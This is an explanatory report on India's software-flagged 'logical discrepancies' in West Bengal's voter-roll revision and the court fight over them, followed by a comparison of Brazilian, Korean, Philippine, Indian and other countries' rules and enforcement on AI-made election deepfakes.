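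The commission did not use the program in Bihar, where it had about three months to re-register more than 78 million people. The journalists later counted more than 1.4 million suspicious or duplicate entries on the state's final roll. Gyanesh Kumar, the Chief Election Commissioner, said in August 2025 that officials had to make a field check and give the voter time to respond before striking off a name.

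On 24 November the commission gave the Supreme Court a different reason. It said the program's accuracy was "variable", large numbers of the similar entries had turned out not to be duplicates, and it had last used the technology in 2023. Officials would look for duplicates by hand instead. The Reporters' Collective describes this as the commission calling its own software defective, which is stronger than what the commission told the court.

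Eight days later the program was running again. The journalists filmed it on booth-level officers' phones, but their account of how officials handled the flags relies on interviews, mostly anonymous. They published claims from these interviews only when at least three officials independently supported them. Eight officials in two states told them that the commission had issued no written procedure. The app offered two choices for each flagged voter, "verified" or "uncollectable", and a district magistrate said that booth-level officers would visit or notify voters "as they see fit". The registration rules require a notice and 15 days to reply before officials delete a name on their own initiative.

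The commission had left itself some room to use such tools, because it also told the court that it was open to technology wherever it found a more effective tool. A program that raises many false alarms can still be useful if someone investigates each alarm. The old manual required that investigation, but according to the officials, the commission dropped that step.

### Links to the old rolls

In December 2025 the commission added a second program, which checked voters' family links. People in the second phase did not need documents if they could find themselves or a relative on the rolls of 2002–2004, the last time the commission had revised the rolls this thoroughly. Kumar said this moved the burden of proof from citizens to the database. Officials classed everybody else as "unmapped" and asked them for one of about a dozen documents. The linking had four steps:

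1. The commission turned the old paper rolls into digital files.
2. A booth-level officer helped each household to find a relative on the old roll and recorded the link on a form.
3. The officer typed the form into a phone app.
4. The program compared the typed details with the old entry, applied a set of rules and listed anyone who broke one as a "logical discrepancy".

The rules were clearly meant to catch anyone with no right to vote who picked a stranger from the old roll and claimed to be that person's child. A man with thirty claimed children, or one only eight years older than his supposed son, is therefore worth checking. But the commission published no list of the rules, and the versions that became public differ. They came from officials who spoke to The Reporters' Collective and from documents that the parties gave the Supreme Court.

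| Check | Journalists' account, December 2025 | Journalists' account, January 2026 | Supreme Court, 19 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative's name | Must match the old roll | Must match the old roll | Father's name must match |
| Age gap to a parent | 18 to 45 years | 15 to 45 years | No more than 50 years |
| Age gap to a grandparent | More than 50 years | At least 40 years | At least 40 years |
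| Voters linked to one person | Not reported | No more than six | No more than six |
| Gender | Not reported | Must fit the voter's name | Not mentioned |

A voter whose father was 47 when the voter was born broke the rule the journalists described but not the one the court recorded. The Reporters' Collective found that the commission kept adjusting the program in at least one state while officials were using it, which may explain the differences. Officials may also have misremembered thresholds they were never given in writing.

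Honest families break these rules too. Seven siblings who all name the same father exceed the limit of six. A woman who had a child at 18 fails the January age test if the old roll understates her age by four years, because the age gap then appears to be 14 years.

In Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, the lists of discrepancies appeared on officers' phones around 18–20 December, only about a week before the draft roll was due on the 26th. One booth-level officer told the journalists that the whole job had been finished and now had to start again. The commission moved the deadline to 31 December.

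### How a correct name fails

The name check was especially prone to error in West Bengal because most of the 2002 roll was in Bengali script and the new records were in English. According to The Reporters' Collective, a computer converted the old names into English letters before the program compared them.

The surname Xalxo is common among the Oraon, a tribal community near the border with Jharkhand, and most families spell it that way in English. The software transliterated the Bengali spelling by its sound, as Khalkho, and flagged a mismatch. It also flagged voters over ordinary abbreviations, such as Md for Mohammed or Sk for Sheikh. Banerjee is the anglicised form of Bandopadhyay, but a string-matching program treats the two as different names unless it is programmed to link them. Krishnan's *Logical discrepancy but illogical interim orders?* reports that Kalyan Banerjee, a senior lawyer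 and member of parliament, told the Supreme Court that his own son was on the list because of this mismatch.

A looser comparison would not have solved the problem. Turning Xalxo into Khalkho takes four edits, replacing each x with a k and adding an h after each k. A program that matched names up to four edits apart would also match Das and Roy, which are unrelated and only three edits apart. A table of equivalent names would have worked much better, and booth-level officers could have supplied most of the entries from memory.

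Converting the old roll into digital form introduced new errors. An unnamed senior state-level official told the journalists that nobody had tested the conversion and that it might be 95 per cent accurate or 60 per cent. These figures are guesses, and it matters whether they refer to characters or whole names. If 95 per cent of characters were right, a twelve-letter name would come out correctly only about 54 per cent of the time (0.95 to the power of 12).

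West Bengal had about 76 million voters, so a 1 per cent error rate would wrongly flag 760,000 of them. If converting the old roll and typing the new form each introduce errors into 1 per cent of records, the total is nearly 2 per cent, or about 1.5 million people.

In a letter to district officials on 29 December, the office of West Bengal's chief electoral officer, who heads the commission's work in the state, admitted to "sporadic errors" in converting the 2002 rolls into CSV, a plain spreadsheet format. Some voters appeared as unmapped because their own or their parents' entries on the paper roll were missing from the digital one. The office allowed officials to check the paper roll and excuse those voters from attending a hearing. The letter did not cover voters flagged over spelling.

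### The totals

The Reporters' Collective obtained internal summaries for two states. By mid-December the family-link program had flagged 13.1 million voters in West Bengal (17.11 per cent) and 23.5 million in Madhya Pradesh (41.22 per cent). The West Bengal percentage is a share of the roll before the revision, which had 76,637,529 names according to The Wire. As a share of the smaller December draft roll, it would be 18.5 per cent.

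The later totals for West Bengal look contradictory because they count different things. The Supreme Court of India's order of 19 January in *Mostari Banu versus The Election Commission of India* (2026) is the most reliable source for the number of notices. News On AIR (2026), the state broadcaster's news service, gave a lower number for the discrepancy list in its report on the same hearing.

| Date | Voters | What the number covers |
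|---|---|---|
| Mid-December 2025 | 13.1 million | Flagged for discrepancies (internal summary) |
| 2 January 2026 | 9.5 million | Still flagged (unnamed sources in the state office, in *The Hindu*) |
| 19 January | 12.5 million | Discrepancy list (broadcaster's report of the hearing) |
| 19 January | 13.6 million | Discrepancy list (written order) |
| 19 January | 14.0 million | Notices of all kinds (written order) |
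| 24 January | Over 15 million | Notices prepared (internal data) |
| 28 February | 6,006,675 | Cases still undecided when the commission published the final roll |

The total fell in late December because the commission let local staff disregard minor errors. It rose again after the commission added new filters, according to The Reporters' Collective. The written order is more reliable than the broadcaster's report of the same day, but the order's figures are hard to reconcile. Subtracting the number of discrepancies from the number of notices leaves only 400,000 people, but the December draft had more than 3.2 million unmapped voters, so the categories probably overlap.

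Nobody has published a similar series for Madhya Pradesh. The journalists report that officials in several states gave up checking the flagged voters once they saw how many there were. Most flagged voters in Madhya Pradesh may therefore have been unaffected, which would make the program pointless there but much less harmful than in West Bengal.

### Four thousand signatures a day

The commission told the Supreme Court that no system generated notices automatically and that electoral registration officers, who are legally responsible for the roll in each constituency, signed them "after application of mind". Two of these officers told The Reporters' Collective, anonymously, that they and a few deputies were signing 4,000 to 5,000 notices a day.

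The court's figures support their account. West Bengal has 294 constituencies, so 13.6 million discrepancy notices come to about 46,000 in each. Reviewing them in two weeks would mean about 3,300 a day, and more in heavily flagged areas. At 4,000 a day, one person working eight hours would have about seven seconds for each notice, or under half a minute with three deputies helping. Even without the unnamed officials' account, these figures make serious review of each notice implausible.

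An official in the state election office said that registration officers opened the software, saw how many notices it had generated for an area and gave the command to print them. The official said it was "a question of degree, I suppose" whether that counted as applying one's mind.

Booth-level officers had the local knowledge to catch most false positives, but they had good reason to send notices anyway. An officer who cleared someone later found to be ineligible would be held responsible, while an officer who sent an unnecessary notice faced no consequences. One told the journalists that even a one-syllable difference led to a notice because "I will not risk it". Another thought that half of the people summoned from the booth did not need to be. These are two officers' impressions, and nobody has measured the share across the state.

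### The Supreme Court steps in

On 19 January 2026 the court ordered the commission to display the names on the discrepancy list at village council buildings, block offices and city ward offices. Voters got ten more days to respond after the display. They could send a representative, such as a party's booth agent, and officials had to be ready to hear them and certify receipt of their papers.

Ten days later the court made a similar order for Tamil Nadu, where about 11.6 million people had received notices. In *R. Siva versus Election Commission of India* (Supreme Court of India, 2026), the judges specified that the lists would contain a brief reason for each discrepancy, and said they expected the commission to follow the same procedure wherever the revision was under way. A voter who knows only that a computer found a discrepancy cannot tell whether to bring a birth certificate or proof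 that two spellings are the same name.

Mamata Banerjee, then West Bengal's chief minister, went to the court in February to challenge the revision. The judges declined to stop it, but they assigned judicial officers to decide the doubtful cases because the state government and the commission distrusted each other.

By early April those officers had decided nearly 6 million cases. The Week's *Voters in the dark as 90.82 lakh names deleted from West Bengal* (2026) reports that they kept about 3.27 million voters and found 2.72 million ineligible.

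### The 47 per cent

The commission used this outcome in its defence. *Can't Interfere with Poll Results* (Roy, 2026) reports that the commission's lawyer told the Supreme Court on 13 April that judicial officers had rejected 47 per cent of the cases. That figure is roughly right, since The Week's totals give 45 per cent, and Banerjee's lawyer had earlier reached the same figure from an incomplete count. The argument is that the software had identified a real problem, because independent officers found nearly half of these voters ineligible.

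However, the rate applies only to the 6 million cases that remained after registration officers had dealt with the rest of the 13.6 million people the program flagged. The commission had also removed 546,000 people on the draft roll before the judicial officers finished. Even if all of these and all 2.72 million later removals came from the discrepancy list, they would make up only 24 per cent of the people flagged. At least three in four flagged voters kept their place on the roll, so most flags were wrong.

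A rejection is also weaker evidence than a finding of fraud, since it may only mean that a voter's papers did not satisfy the officer. Justice Joymalya Bagchi remarked in passing at the same hearing that 70 per cent accuracy would be excellent for someone going through 1,000 documents a day. His figure was not a measurement, but if 30 per cent of 6 million decisions were wrong, 1.8 million voters would have been wrongly removed or wrongly kept. Chief Justice Surya Kant replied, "We cannot doubt the judicial officers," when a lawyer complained that the officers had not recorded reasons for rejecting people.

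Bagchi was more critical of the commission's change of method. In Bihar there had been no discrepancy list, and the commission had told the court that people on the old roll need not produce documents. In West Bengal, officials rejected voters for reasons drawn from the old roll. The commission's lawyer answered that people still had to show they were the person listed. "Now you are improvising," Bagchi said. He also said that voters were caught between two constitutional authorities and needed a robust appeal system. These remarks from the bench did not decide the case.

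### Removed and restored

West Bengal's revision deleted 9.08 million names, but the discrepancy program cannot have caused most of the deletions. The commission had already left about 5.82 million people off the draft roll in December because it received no form from them. Many had died, moved away or registered twice. The remaining deletions, about 36 per cent of the total, were the 546,000 made by 28 February and the 2.72 million made by judicial officers. Some of these were of unmapped voters, whom the discrepancy rules did not affect.

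Other published totals are consistent with this one. Supreme Court Observer gives a reduction of 8.39 million, probably because it subtracts newly added voters. Bar and Bench's *West Bengal SIR* reports a fall of 15 per cent between 2024 and 28 February 2026. That figure counts the 6 million undecided voters as missing from the roll, although officers later restored more than half of them.

The people removed had almost no chance of getting back on the roll before the election. The roll closed on 9 April, and voting took place on 23 and 29 April. The court refused to let people vote while their appeals were pending, but allowed those who had won before the cut-off to vote. The Quint reports that the Sabar Institute, a Kolkata research organisation, searched the lists for all 80,719 polling booths during the first phase of voting and found only 139 voters restored by the tribunals.

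By 7 August the 19 appeal tribunals had decided 82,782 cases, and in 75,443 of them (91 per cent) the voter ended up on the roll. The Wire points out that the 91 per cent figure, widely quoted as the proportion of wrongly deleted voters who won, combines appeals by deleted voters with appeals by people objecting to voters whom a judicial officer had cleared. "Included" could therefore mean either that a deleted voter's appeal succeeded or that an objection failed. The decided cases may also not be typical, so the figure cannot be applied to everyone removed.

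The number of deleted voters who appealed was also in dispute. Lawyers told the court in August that it was only about 700,000, but Roy reports in *SIR did not affect electoral results* that the commission's own count in September was 2,221,118, out of 3,831,429 appeals in total. The tribunals had decided 126,194 appeals. Even if all of those concerned deleted voters, more than 2 million deleted voters would still be waiting. At the pace of the first five months, about 552 cases a day, clearing their appeals would take ten years.

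The other 1.6 million appeals sought to remove people who were already on the roll. Roy's *West Bengal SIR appeals against voter inclusions filed by State CEO's office* reports that in October the commission told the court that the state chief electoral officer's staff had filed these appeals and had never brought them to the commission. On 23 November the court put the appeals on hold, told the tribunals to hear deleted voters first and ordered more tribunals, Roy reports in *West Bengal SIR*. Municipal elections in the state were due two weeks later.

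Some cases were resolved sooner because of who was involved. Sahidullah Munshi, a former judge of the Calcutta High Court, submitted documents twice without mentioning the judgeship, and officials still marked Munshi as "not found". They restored the name after the incident became public. The Wire reports that the state government decided to keep paying welfare benefits to deleted voters only if they had appealed, and they had 15 days to appeal.

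Using surnames, The Wire estimated that 70 per cent of the people on the commission's lists of voters deleted after adjudication were Muslim, compared with 24 per cent of the electorate. Surnames are an approximate guide to religion, and the lists reflect officers' decisions as well as the software's flags. The Reporters' Collective found discrepancy notices concentrated in Malda and Murshidabad, two Muslim-majority districts that border Bangladesh. Few voters there had been unmapped, which means that most could point to themselves or a relative on the 2002 roll. They were flagged over discrepancies in their details, which are more likely for people with abbreviated names or large families. This weakens the argument that the notices were concentrated there because of illegal immigration.

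### The commission's case

The commission's main argument is legal. Rediff's *EC strongly defends TN, Bengal SIR in SC, denies mass voter deletion* (2025) reports its position that the constitution and election law entitle it to assess voters' eligibility, including their citizenship, and that claims of mass disenfranchisement served "vested political interests". The commission also told the court that 99.77 per cent of West Bengal's voters had received forms. This figure addresses the charge that officials missed people at the start, but not the discrepancy flags, which the program raised after the forms came back.

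On 27 May 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the Bihar revision. The judges found that the commission could depart from its routine procedure, that the measures were not manifestly excessive, and that officials could rebut the presumption that someone on the roll is entitled to be there. The commission then argued that the ruling also settled the West Bengal dispute, but the court corrected it on 28 October. Roy reports in *We are yet to decide on validity of logical discrepancy in SIR* that the judges had allowed the discrepancy category in West Bengal only as an interim measure and had never ruled on its legality. The court has still not given a final judgment on that question.

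The commission also denies that the removals changed who won. Derek O'Brien, a member of parliament from Banerjee's party, the Trinamool Congress, asked the court to order new polls in 31 seats. The commission replied that in four of them, judicial officers had removed fewer people than the party's losing margin, and that in 21 seats the party had won, the removals exceeded its winning margin. The first point is strong for those four seats but leaves the other 27 open. The second shows that removals exceeded the margin in many places, whoever won, so it offers little reassurance that they didn't affect the results.

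Comparison with other states helps the commission more. Uttar Pradesh's roll shrank by 13.3 per cent and Chhattisgarh's by 11.8 per cent, against 10.9 per cent in West Bengal, the state with the most litigation. Deshpande, in *Why a former SC judge and a sitting one are wrong*, argues that the tiny number of appeals elsewhere shows that officials did not delete eligible people. That inference is shaky because voters marked as absent, moved, dead or duplicated had no appeal process, and officials told them to apply again as if they were new voters.

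### Why fixed rules do not make it harmless

None of the checks in the table requires machine learning, and a clerk could apply them all by hand. The software may have used machine learning to read scanned Bengali or convert it into English, as such programs often do, but the commission has not disclosed how either step worked.

The commission did not publish the software's fixed rules, so voters, their lawyers and even the officials running the hearings had to piece them together. It advises parties to label campaign material made with AI, but has published no comparable account of its own programs. The five rules and their thresholds would have fitted on one page, and people named Xalxo or Banerjee could have spotted the problem within a day.

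Even with a better program, officers would still have had only seconds for each notice, and voters would still have had to disprove a suspicion raised by software rather than by a person.

A small trial could have revealed most of this before anyone received a notice. The commission could have drawn 1,000 flagged voters at random from West Bengal's list and asked their booth-level officers to visit them. Fewer than one in 80 officers would have had to make any visits, and the commission would have known the share of false positives to within about three percentage points.

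## Rules on AI-made campaign material

India's Election Commission has told political parties how much of the screen a label on an AI-made video must cover. Brazil's electoral court and the Philippine commission have also written rules for campaigns that use AI. South Korea's parliament added a ban to the election law, and the National Election Commission applies it.

All four countries ask campaigns to label material that AI made or altered. Brazil and South Korea also ban some material even when it is correctly labelled, and most of the argument is about these bans.

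| | Brazil | South Korea | Philippines | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Resolutions of the electoral court | Act of parliament | Commission resolution for the 2025 elections | Advisories to parties |
| What it forbids | Fake audio or video of a person that helps or harms a candidate; near polling day, any new AI content showing candidates or public figures | Realistic AI-made sound, images or video used for campaigning | Deepfakes that spread false information; AI material without disclosure | Misleading or unlabelled AI material |
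| When | Deepfakes at any time; the wider ban from 72 hours before to 24 hours after the vote | 90 days before the vote until election day; labels before that | Election and campaign period | During elections |
| Whom it binds | Campaigns and online platforms | Everyone | Candidates and parties; anyone who spreads false information | Parties and candidates |
| Penalty | Removal; loss of candidacy or office | Up to seven years in prison, or a fine of 10–50 million won | One to six years in prison and a ban from public office | Removal within three hours |

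### Brazil

Brazil's electoral court, the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, set out its main rules in *Resolução nº 23.732, de 27 de fevereiro de 2024* (2024). Whoever is responsible for campaign material made or altered with AI must say so plainly and name the technology. An audio clip needs the statement at the start, a still image needs a watermark and an audio description, a video must meet both the audio and image requirements, and a leaflet needs a notice on every printed side. Campaigns need no label for improving the quality of a picture or recording, for logos, or for the common montages that put a candidate and an ally in one photograph.

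Brazil's resolution forbids synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters a person's image or voice to help or harm a candidate. The ban applies even if the material is labelled or the person consented, and it covers living, dead and fictitious people. The cloned voice of José Lavat in INE's video would have been illegal in a Brazilian campaign even with his family's consent.

A candidate who breaks this rule can lose their registration, or their office if elected. The court can therefore act after the vote, when removing a video no longer helps. A more graduated companion resolution on electoral offences (Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, 2026) treats illegal synthetic content as misuse of the media, and as abuse of political and economic power only if the circumstances justify it.

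In March 2026 the court added a short period of silence around the vote, but press accounts differ on what it covers. *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections* (Richter, 2026) led with a ban on posting modified content, while an interview in Correio Braziliense (2026) mentioned only content that uses candidates.

The Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) restricts new content that AI made or altered and that uses the image, voice or statements of a candidate or public figure. Nobody may publish, repost or pay to promote such content from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after, even if it is labelled. Other AI content stays under the ordinary rules, so a campaign could post a labelled AI drawing of a new hospital on the eve of the election.

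A labelled picture of a candidate that is already online can apparently stay up. But the resolution also bans reposting, and it does not specify whether a picture from the previous week counts as new if a supporter shares it again on Saturday.

The 2024 rules already forbid fake audio and video of candidates all year, so the window mainly affects still images, which the deepfake ban does not include. It may also cover trivial edits, because the court exempted improvements to picture quality from the labelling duty but not from the window. On a literal reading, a campaign could not post a new photograph of its candidate that it had brightened with AI.

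In *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa*, the Brazilian electoral law specialists Coura, Liz and Gomes object to the distinction between AI content that campaigns must label and deepfakes that they must not publish, arguing that the rules treat similar things differently. People used to make deepfakes by altering a real video, but generative AI can now produce the same result without one, so a campaign may struggle to tell which of the two it has made.

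Brazil also puts more responsibility on platforms than the other three countries do. A platform that fails to immediately remove unlabelled or forbidden synthetic content during the election period shares civil and administrative liability for it, even without a court order. Under the 2026 changes, a platform that knows of a removal order must also remove near-identical copies without a new order. Platforms must write compliance plans with measurable targets, and the same resolution limits what their chatbots may say about candidates.

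The 2026 resolution also lets a judge reverse the burden of proof if the complainant would find it excessively hard to show that a clip was manipulated. The defendant must then show how and at which stages they used AI, and that the information is true. This helps candidates who have no forensic expert, but it could hurt someone who publishes a genuine recording from an anonymous source. That person may know nothing about how the recording was made, and a politician caught on tape has a strong incentive to call it fake. The requirement that the judge give reasons for the reversal offers some protection.

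### South Korea

The Korean ban lasts much longer than Brazil's window and applies to everyone, including ordinary voters. Parliament passed it in December 2023. According to The Asia Business Daily's *'Deepfake Election Campaign' Ban Law Passes Subcommittee of Political Reform Special Committee*, members had disagreed sharply over how much use of the technology to allow. They compromised by allowing labelled use in normal times, with a complete ban from 90 days before an election.

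During those 90 days, nobody may produce, edit, distribute, screen or post AI-made sound, images or video for campaigning if they are hard to tell from reality. Before that period, failing to label such material can bring a fine of up to 10 million won (about €6,800).

For the local elections of 3 June 2026 the ban began on 5 March, eleven weeks before the official campaign opened. The National Election Commission, whose Korean name is 중앙선거관리위원회, explained how it reads the law in a casebook, 중앙선거관리위원회's *정치관계법 사례예시집* (2026):

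- A label does not make a deepfake legal during the 90 days, and campaigners must delete older ones before the period starts.
- Text is exempt, even if a chatbot wrote it and someone posts a screenshot of it.
- Editing a photograph by hand in a program such as Photoshop is legal, but using the program's AI functions may not be.
- A cartoon character that speaks with a candidate's real voice can be illegal if viewers could mistake the scene as a whole for a real event.

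The commission also does not ask whether a careful viewer, or one who knew the background, could spot the fake. This makes the test easier to apply but disadvantages satire, which usually depends on the audience knowing the background.

Some uses remain legal because they do not count as campaigning. A member of parliament may use a deepfake to report on their own work, and parties may use one in routine activities or to encourage people to vote. But if a supporter makes the same report on the member's behalf, the commission treats it as campaigning and the ban applies, even if the video is identical.

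Before the June 2025 presidential election, South Korea's election commission warned voters that they could break the law by posting a fake image or cloned voice of a candidate with a message of support. The commission mentioned the trend for AI profile pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company, according to 한국법률일보, a Korean legal newspaper. The commission also met with web portals and chatbot companies, where it took the position that any content that might mislead voters breaks the law, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Fake Videos Created with 'Deepfake' Related to Presidential Election Prohibited*.

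The test of realism can still be hard to apply. *Deepfakes, real votes*, a report on the 2026 local elections, describes a controversy over a picture that showed, from behind, a man in a party jacket walking through a market. He resembled Cho Kuk, a candidate. Such a picture may suggest that a politician went somewhere without clearly showing that politician.

### The Philippines

COMELEC regulated campaign accounts and disclosure for the May 2025 elections through Resolution 11064, *Guidelines on the Use of Social Media, Artificial Intelligence, and Internet Technology* (2024). The resolution required candidates and parties to register their campaign accounts, websites and podcasts by 13 December 2024, and to sign a notarised promise not to use them for disinformation.

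The first version extended this duty to anyone who ran an account mainly to elect or defeat a candidate. A supporter with a fan page would have needed a form, a copy of an identity document and a notarised affidavit. Election lawyers had already advised a lighter approach. *Comelec urged to regulate AI and deepfakes, not content* (Galaura, 2024) reports that in July 2024 Ona Caritos of the Legal Network for Truthful Elections urged COMELEC to concentrate on transparency.

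COMELEC's chairman, George Garcia, said in November that the resolution would not infringe candidates' freedom of expression (ABS-CBN, *Comelec*, 2024). But a group of current and former lawmakers had called it "overbroad" in a letter, and that month the commission exempted private individuals from registration. COMELEC also gave up requesting the removal of private supporters' posts that broke campaign rules (Chi, *Comelec drops social media registration rule for candidates' supporters*, 2024). The amended resolution called freedom of expression a cornerstone of a democratic society (PTV News, *Comelec registration not required for private online accounts*).

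The disclosure rules stayed strict for candidates and parties, who must state in their AI-made material that AI manipulated it, explain the nature and extent of the manipulation in detail, and confirm that everyone shown had agreed. Videos must include the statement on screen and in speech, at the beginning and the end.

The rule on text size is close to unworkable. The disclosure must be at least as large as the largest text in the material, so a poster with a slogan in letters ten centimetres high would need its detailed explanation in letters at least that high. A campaign that followed the rule literally would probably remove the slogan or stop using AI for the poster.

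COMELEC bans deepfakes only when someone uses them to spread false information for or against a candidate, or about the election system or COMELEC itself. It also names "cheapfakes", genuine footage in a misleading context, and "softfakes", subtle edits. Its definition of misinformation includes honest mistakes, but the criminal provision behind the resolution covers only people who spread false reports to disrupt the election or confuse voters. A prosecutor would presumably have to prove that purpose.

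If COMELEC's task force finds a violation, it collects evidence, orders the suspect to explain, and can file a criminal complaint. It cannot delete a post itself, so it has to send the platform a request that gives the exact web address and the rule broken. If the platform refuses, the task force has to refer the case to other agencies.

The guidelines covered only the 2025 elections, but the task force was still monitoring social media before the village and youth elections of 2026. Daily Tribune's *Comelec warns vs fake posts claiming barangay polls are postponed* (2026) reports that the task force based its warnings on the general election code, which sets penalties of one to six years in prison without probation, a permanent ban from public office and the loss of voting rights.

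### India

The Election Commission of India works through advisories, which it can issue quickly and without a new law. During the 2024 general election, it told parties to remove fake content within three hours of noticing it (*ECI directs responsible and ethical use of social media platforms*, 2024). In January 2025 it asked them to label images, video and audio that AI had made or significantly altered, according to The Pioneer's *EC issues advisory on use of AI in poll campaigning* (2025).

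The commission became more specific before the Bihar election that autumn. The Election Commission of India's *ECI directs political parties to adhere to MCC and relevant guidelines* (2025) applied the Model Code of Conduct, the commission's rules for parties during elections, to synthetic videos aimed at rivals. The code is not a statute, and its force comes mostly from the commission's authority and publicity.

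Two weeks later, on 24 October, a further advisory set a minimum size for labels. According to The Morung Express' *ECI asks Bihar parties to disclose if campaign content is AI-generated*, a label must cover at least 10 per cent of the visible area, and in a video it must appear at the top of the screen. In an audio clip, it must fill the first 10 per cent of the clip. The caption or metadata must also name whoever made the material. Joy (2025), in *Contaminating level-playing field*, adds that parties must keep internal records of all their AI-generated campaign material. The commission applied the same label sizes to the 2026 Tamil Nadu election, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Conditions For AI Generated Content For Polls*.

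Unlike Brazil's requirement that a label be "explicit, prominent and accessible", the 10 per cent requirement can be checked by measuring the label. The records could also help to trace a disputed clip. But the advisories address parties and candidates, so a party can still rely on anonymous supporters to spread unlabelled fakes.

The Indian government has partly closed that gap through its general rules for online platforms. Since 20 February 2026, platforms have had to label synthetic material and remove unlawful content within three hours of it being flagged (Hogan Lovells, *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*, 2026).

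### Commissions with little power over content

The electoral authorities of the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and the United States can do much less. Their laws mostly require campaigners to say who paid for or authorised an advertisement, and leave voters, the police or the courts to judge its content.

In the United Kingdom, the Elections Act 2022 requires much online campaign material to carry an imprint naming the people behind it. The Electoral Commission can act on a missing imprint, but the imprint does not show whether the material was made with AI. Making a false statement of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct is an offence under the Representation of the People Act 1983, which the police investigate. A fake recording in which a candidate announces an unpopular policy might not be an offence, because it concerns the candidate's politics more than their character.

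The Electoral Commission has asked for the power to have deepfakes taken down. The government introduced a Representation of the People Bill in February 2026, but at that stage it dealt mainly with the voting age, registration and donations.

Australian federal law forbids misleading people about how to cast a vote, but generally allows lies about a policy or an opponent. Tom Rogers described this legal gap to senators in 2024. The government introduced a bill on truth in political advertising that November, but it lapsed at the 2025 election. South Australia and the Australian Capital Territory have such laws, which apply to a false advertisement whether or not AI made it. The federal commission has long been reluctant to judge the truth of advertisements, because the party that lost a ruling would stop seeing it as neutral.

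In Canada, Elections Canada runs the vote, and the Commissioner of Canada Elections investigates offences, which include impersonating a candidate and making certain false statements about one. Parliament wrote these offences without deepfakes in mind. Bill C-65 would have clarified that they apply regardless of the technology used, but it died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. The government introduced another election bill, C-25, in the next Parliament. Until a change like this takes effect, the commissioner has to pursue deepfakes under the existing offences.

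In the United States, the Federal Election Commission decided in September 2024 not to write new rules on AI. It said instead that an existing ban on fraudulently posing as another candidate or party applies to any technology. That ban is narrow, and the commission covers only federal races. More than twenty states now have their own laws on political deepfakes. Texas forbids deceptive deepfakes in the 30 days before an election, and many other states require a label.

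These laws have to survive the First Amendment, which strongly protects political speech. California went furthest in 2024, banning deceptive election deepfakes from 120 days before the vote. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, sued. A federal judge blocked most of the law that October and struck it down in August 2025. California had exempted labeled satire, but its label requirement had the same defect as COMELEC's rule on lettering. The label had to be as large as the largest text in the video, so it would have filled the screen on Kohls's video.

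The judge also struck down a second California law, which required large platforms to remove or label such material, because it conflicted with a federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Brazil's rules on platforms would therefore fail in the United States even if courts considered them good policy.

### Late fakes and free speech

The best argument for a ban is that a correction can come too late. A forged recording released two days before the vote may reach more people than the denial. According to the interview in Correio Braziliense, the damage is often irreversible, and forgers could also simulate fraud in the voting machines or invent statements by the authorities, which would harm trust in the result as well as one candidate. Nunes Marques, the judge who drafted Brazil's 2026 changes, said the window was meant to prevent unwelcome surprises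 at the most critical point of the election.

Officials can also apply a ban on realistic AI-made campaign material faster than a ban on lies. To act on a clip in which a candidate accepts a bribe, they need to establish only that it was made with AI, looks real and is part of a campaign. They don't have to find out within hours whether the candidate ever took a bribe. Lasse Schuldt, who criticises such bans in Verfassungsblog's *Every Fake You Make* (2024), concedes that they are more practical. Singapore had not won a criminal conviction under its 2019 law on online falsehoods, and Schuldt thinks this may be partly because likely harm is difficult to prove.

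Schuldt objects that a government becomes an arbiter of truth when it no longer has to show harm. Like South Korea's rules, Singapore's 2024 bill on election deepfakes did not require proof of harm. However, it covered only realistic material in which a candidate appears to say or do something that never happened, while a video can be illegal in South Korea even if no candidate appears in it. The European Union instead requires disclosure and makes allowances for satire and art.

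Open Net Korea's *Open Net Files a Constitutional Complaint Challenging the Deepfake Prohibition Provisions* (2025) makes the fullest case against the Korean law. The group, which campaigns for free expression online, argues that the ban ignores whether a video is true, whether the person shown agreed, and whether it carries a label. The ban would cover a reconstruction of a real event that nobody filmed, a parody of a candidate's misconduct, and someone who campaigns behind an invented face for fear of retaliation. People who merely share the material face the same penalties as those who made it.

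Its most persuasive point is that the ban was not needed to stop lies. Before parliament passed it, the election commission had said it could already act against false deepfakes under the offence of publishing false facts. The ban adds a quicker way to act against them, along with power over material that is true, satirical or clearly labelled. The added speed is valuable, but the wider power has little to do with preventing the deception of voters.

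The argument about late corrections also supports a much shorter ban than South Korea's, because a candidate has time to answer a fake that appears eighty days before the vote, and a court has time to rule on it. Brazil's window of about four days fits the argument far better. But if a platform removes a lawful post by mistake during such a short window, an appeal is also likely to succeed only after the vote.

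Brazilian platforms have good reason to delete lawful posts, because they may be liable for an illegal video they leave up but risk little more than a complaint if they remove a lawful joke. The 2026 resolution tries to limit this for content such as false claims about the voting machines. Platforms must give users their reasons and a chance to appeal, and users can ask a court to restore a post. The article on synthetic content does not repeat these guarantees. It would be simple to add them, along with an exemption for satire that nobody could reasonably take as real.

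Free-speech groups do not oppose all of Brazil's rules. ARTIGO 19 (2026), a Brazilian free-expression organisation, notes that several civil society groups proposed the ban on secretly paying people to post political content. The ban does not stop anyone from posting their own opinion, so it is easier to defend than rules on what a message may contain.

Bans on AI-made campaign material are hard to enforce in private messages. Brazil's campaign rules exempt messages that people send each other by consent, privately or in restricted groups. The exemption keeps the court from policing family conversations, but a fake recording can spread between family groups the night before the vote, when the window is supposed to protect voters most. South Korea has no such exemption, but according to *Deepfakes, real votes*, officials there told reporters that enforcement is limited in closed online spaces.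 The bans therefore work best against public posts, which opponents and journalists can also see and answer.

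## Enforcement records: removals, complaints and court cases

South Korea publishes the fullest counts of how its election officials have enforced a ban on AI-made campaign material. Its National Election Commission cannot delete posts, so it asks the platform or website to remove them. It made 388 such requests over deepfakes during the 2024 general election, the first under the 90-day ban, and 10,510 during the June 2025 presidential election, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Authorities vow 'strict punishment' for the creation, spread of AI deepfake videos*.

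Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations* reports that the commission had made another 10,319 by 27 May 2026, a week before the local elections. About 1,490 of these came in the previous seven days. At that pace, the total would have reached roughly 11,800 by polling day.

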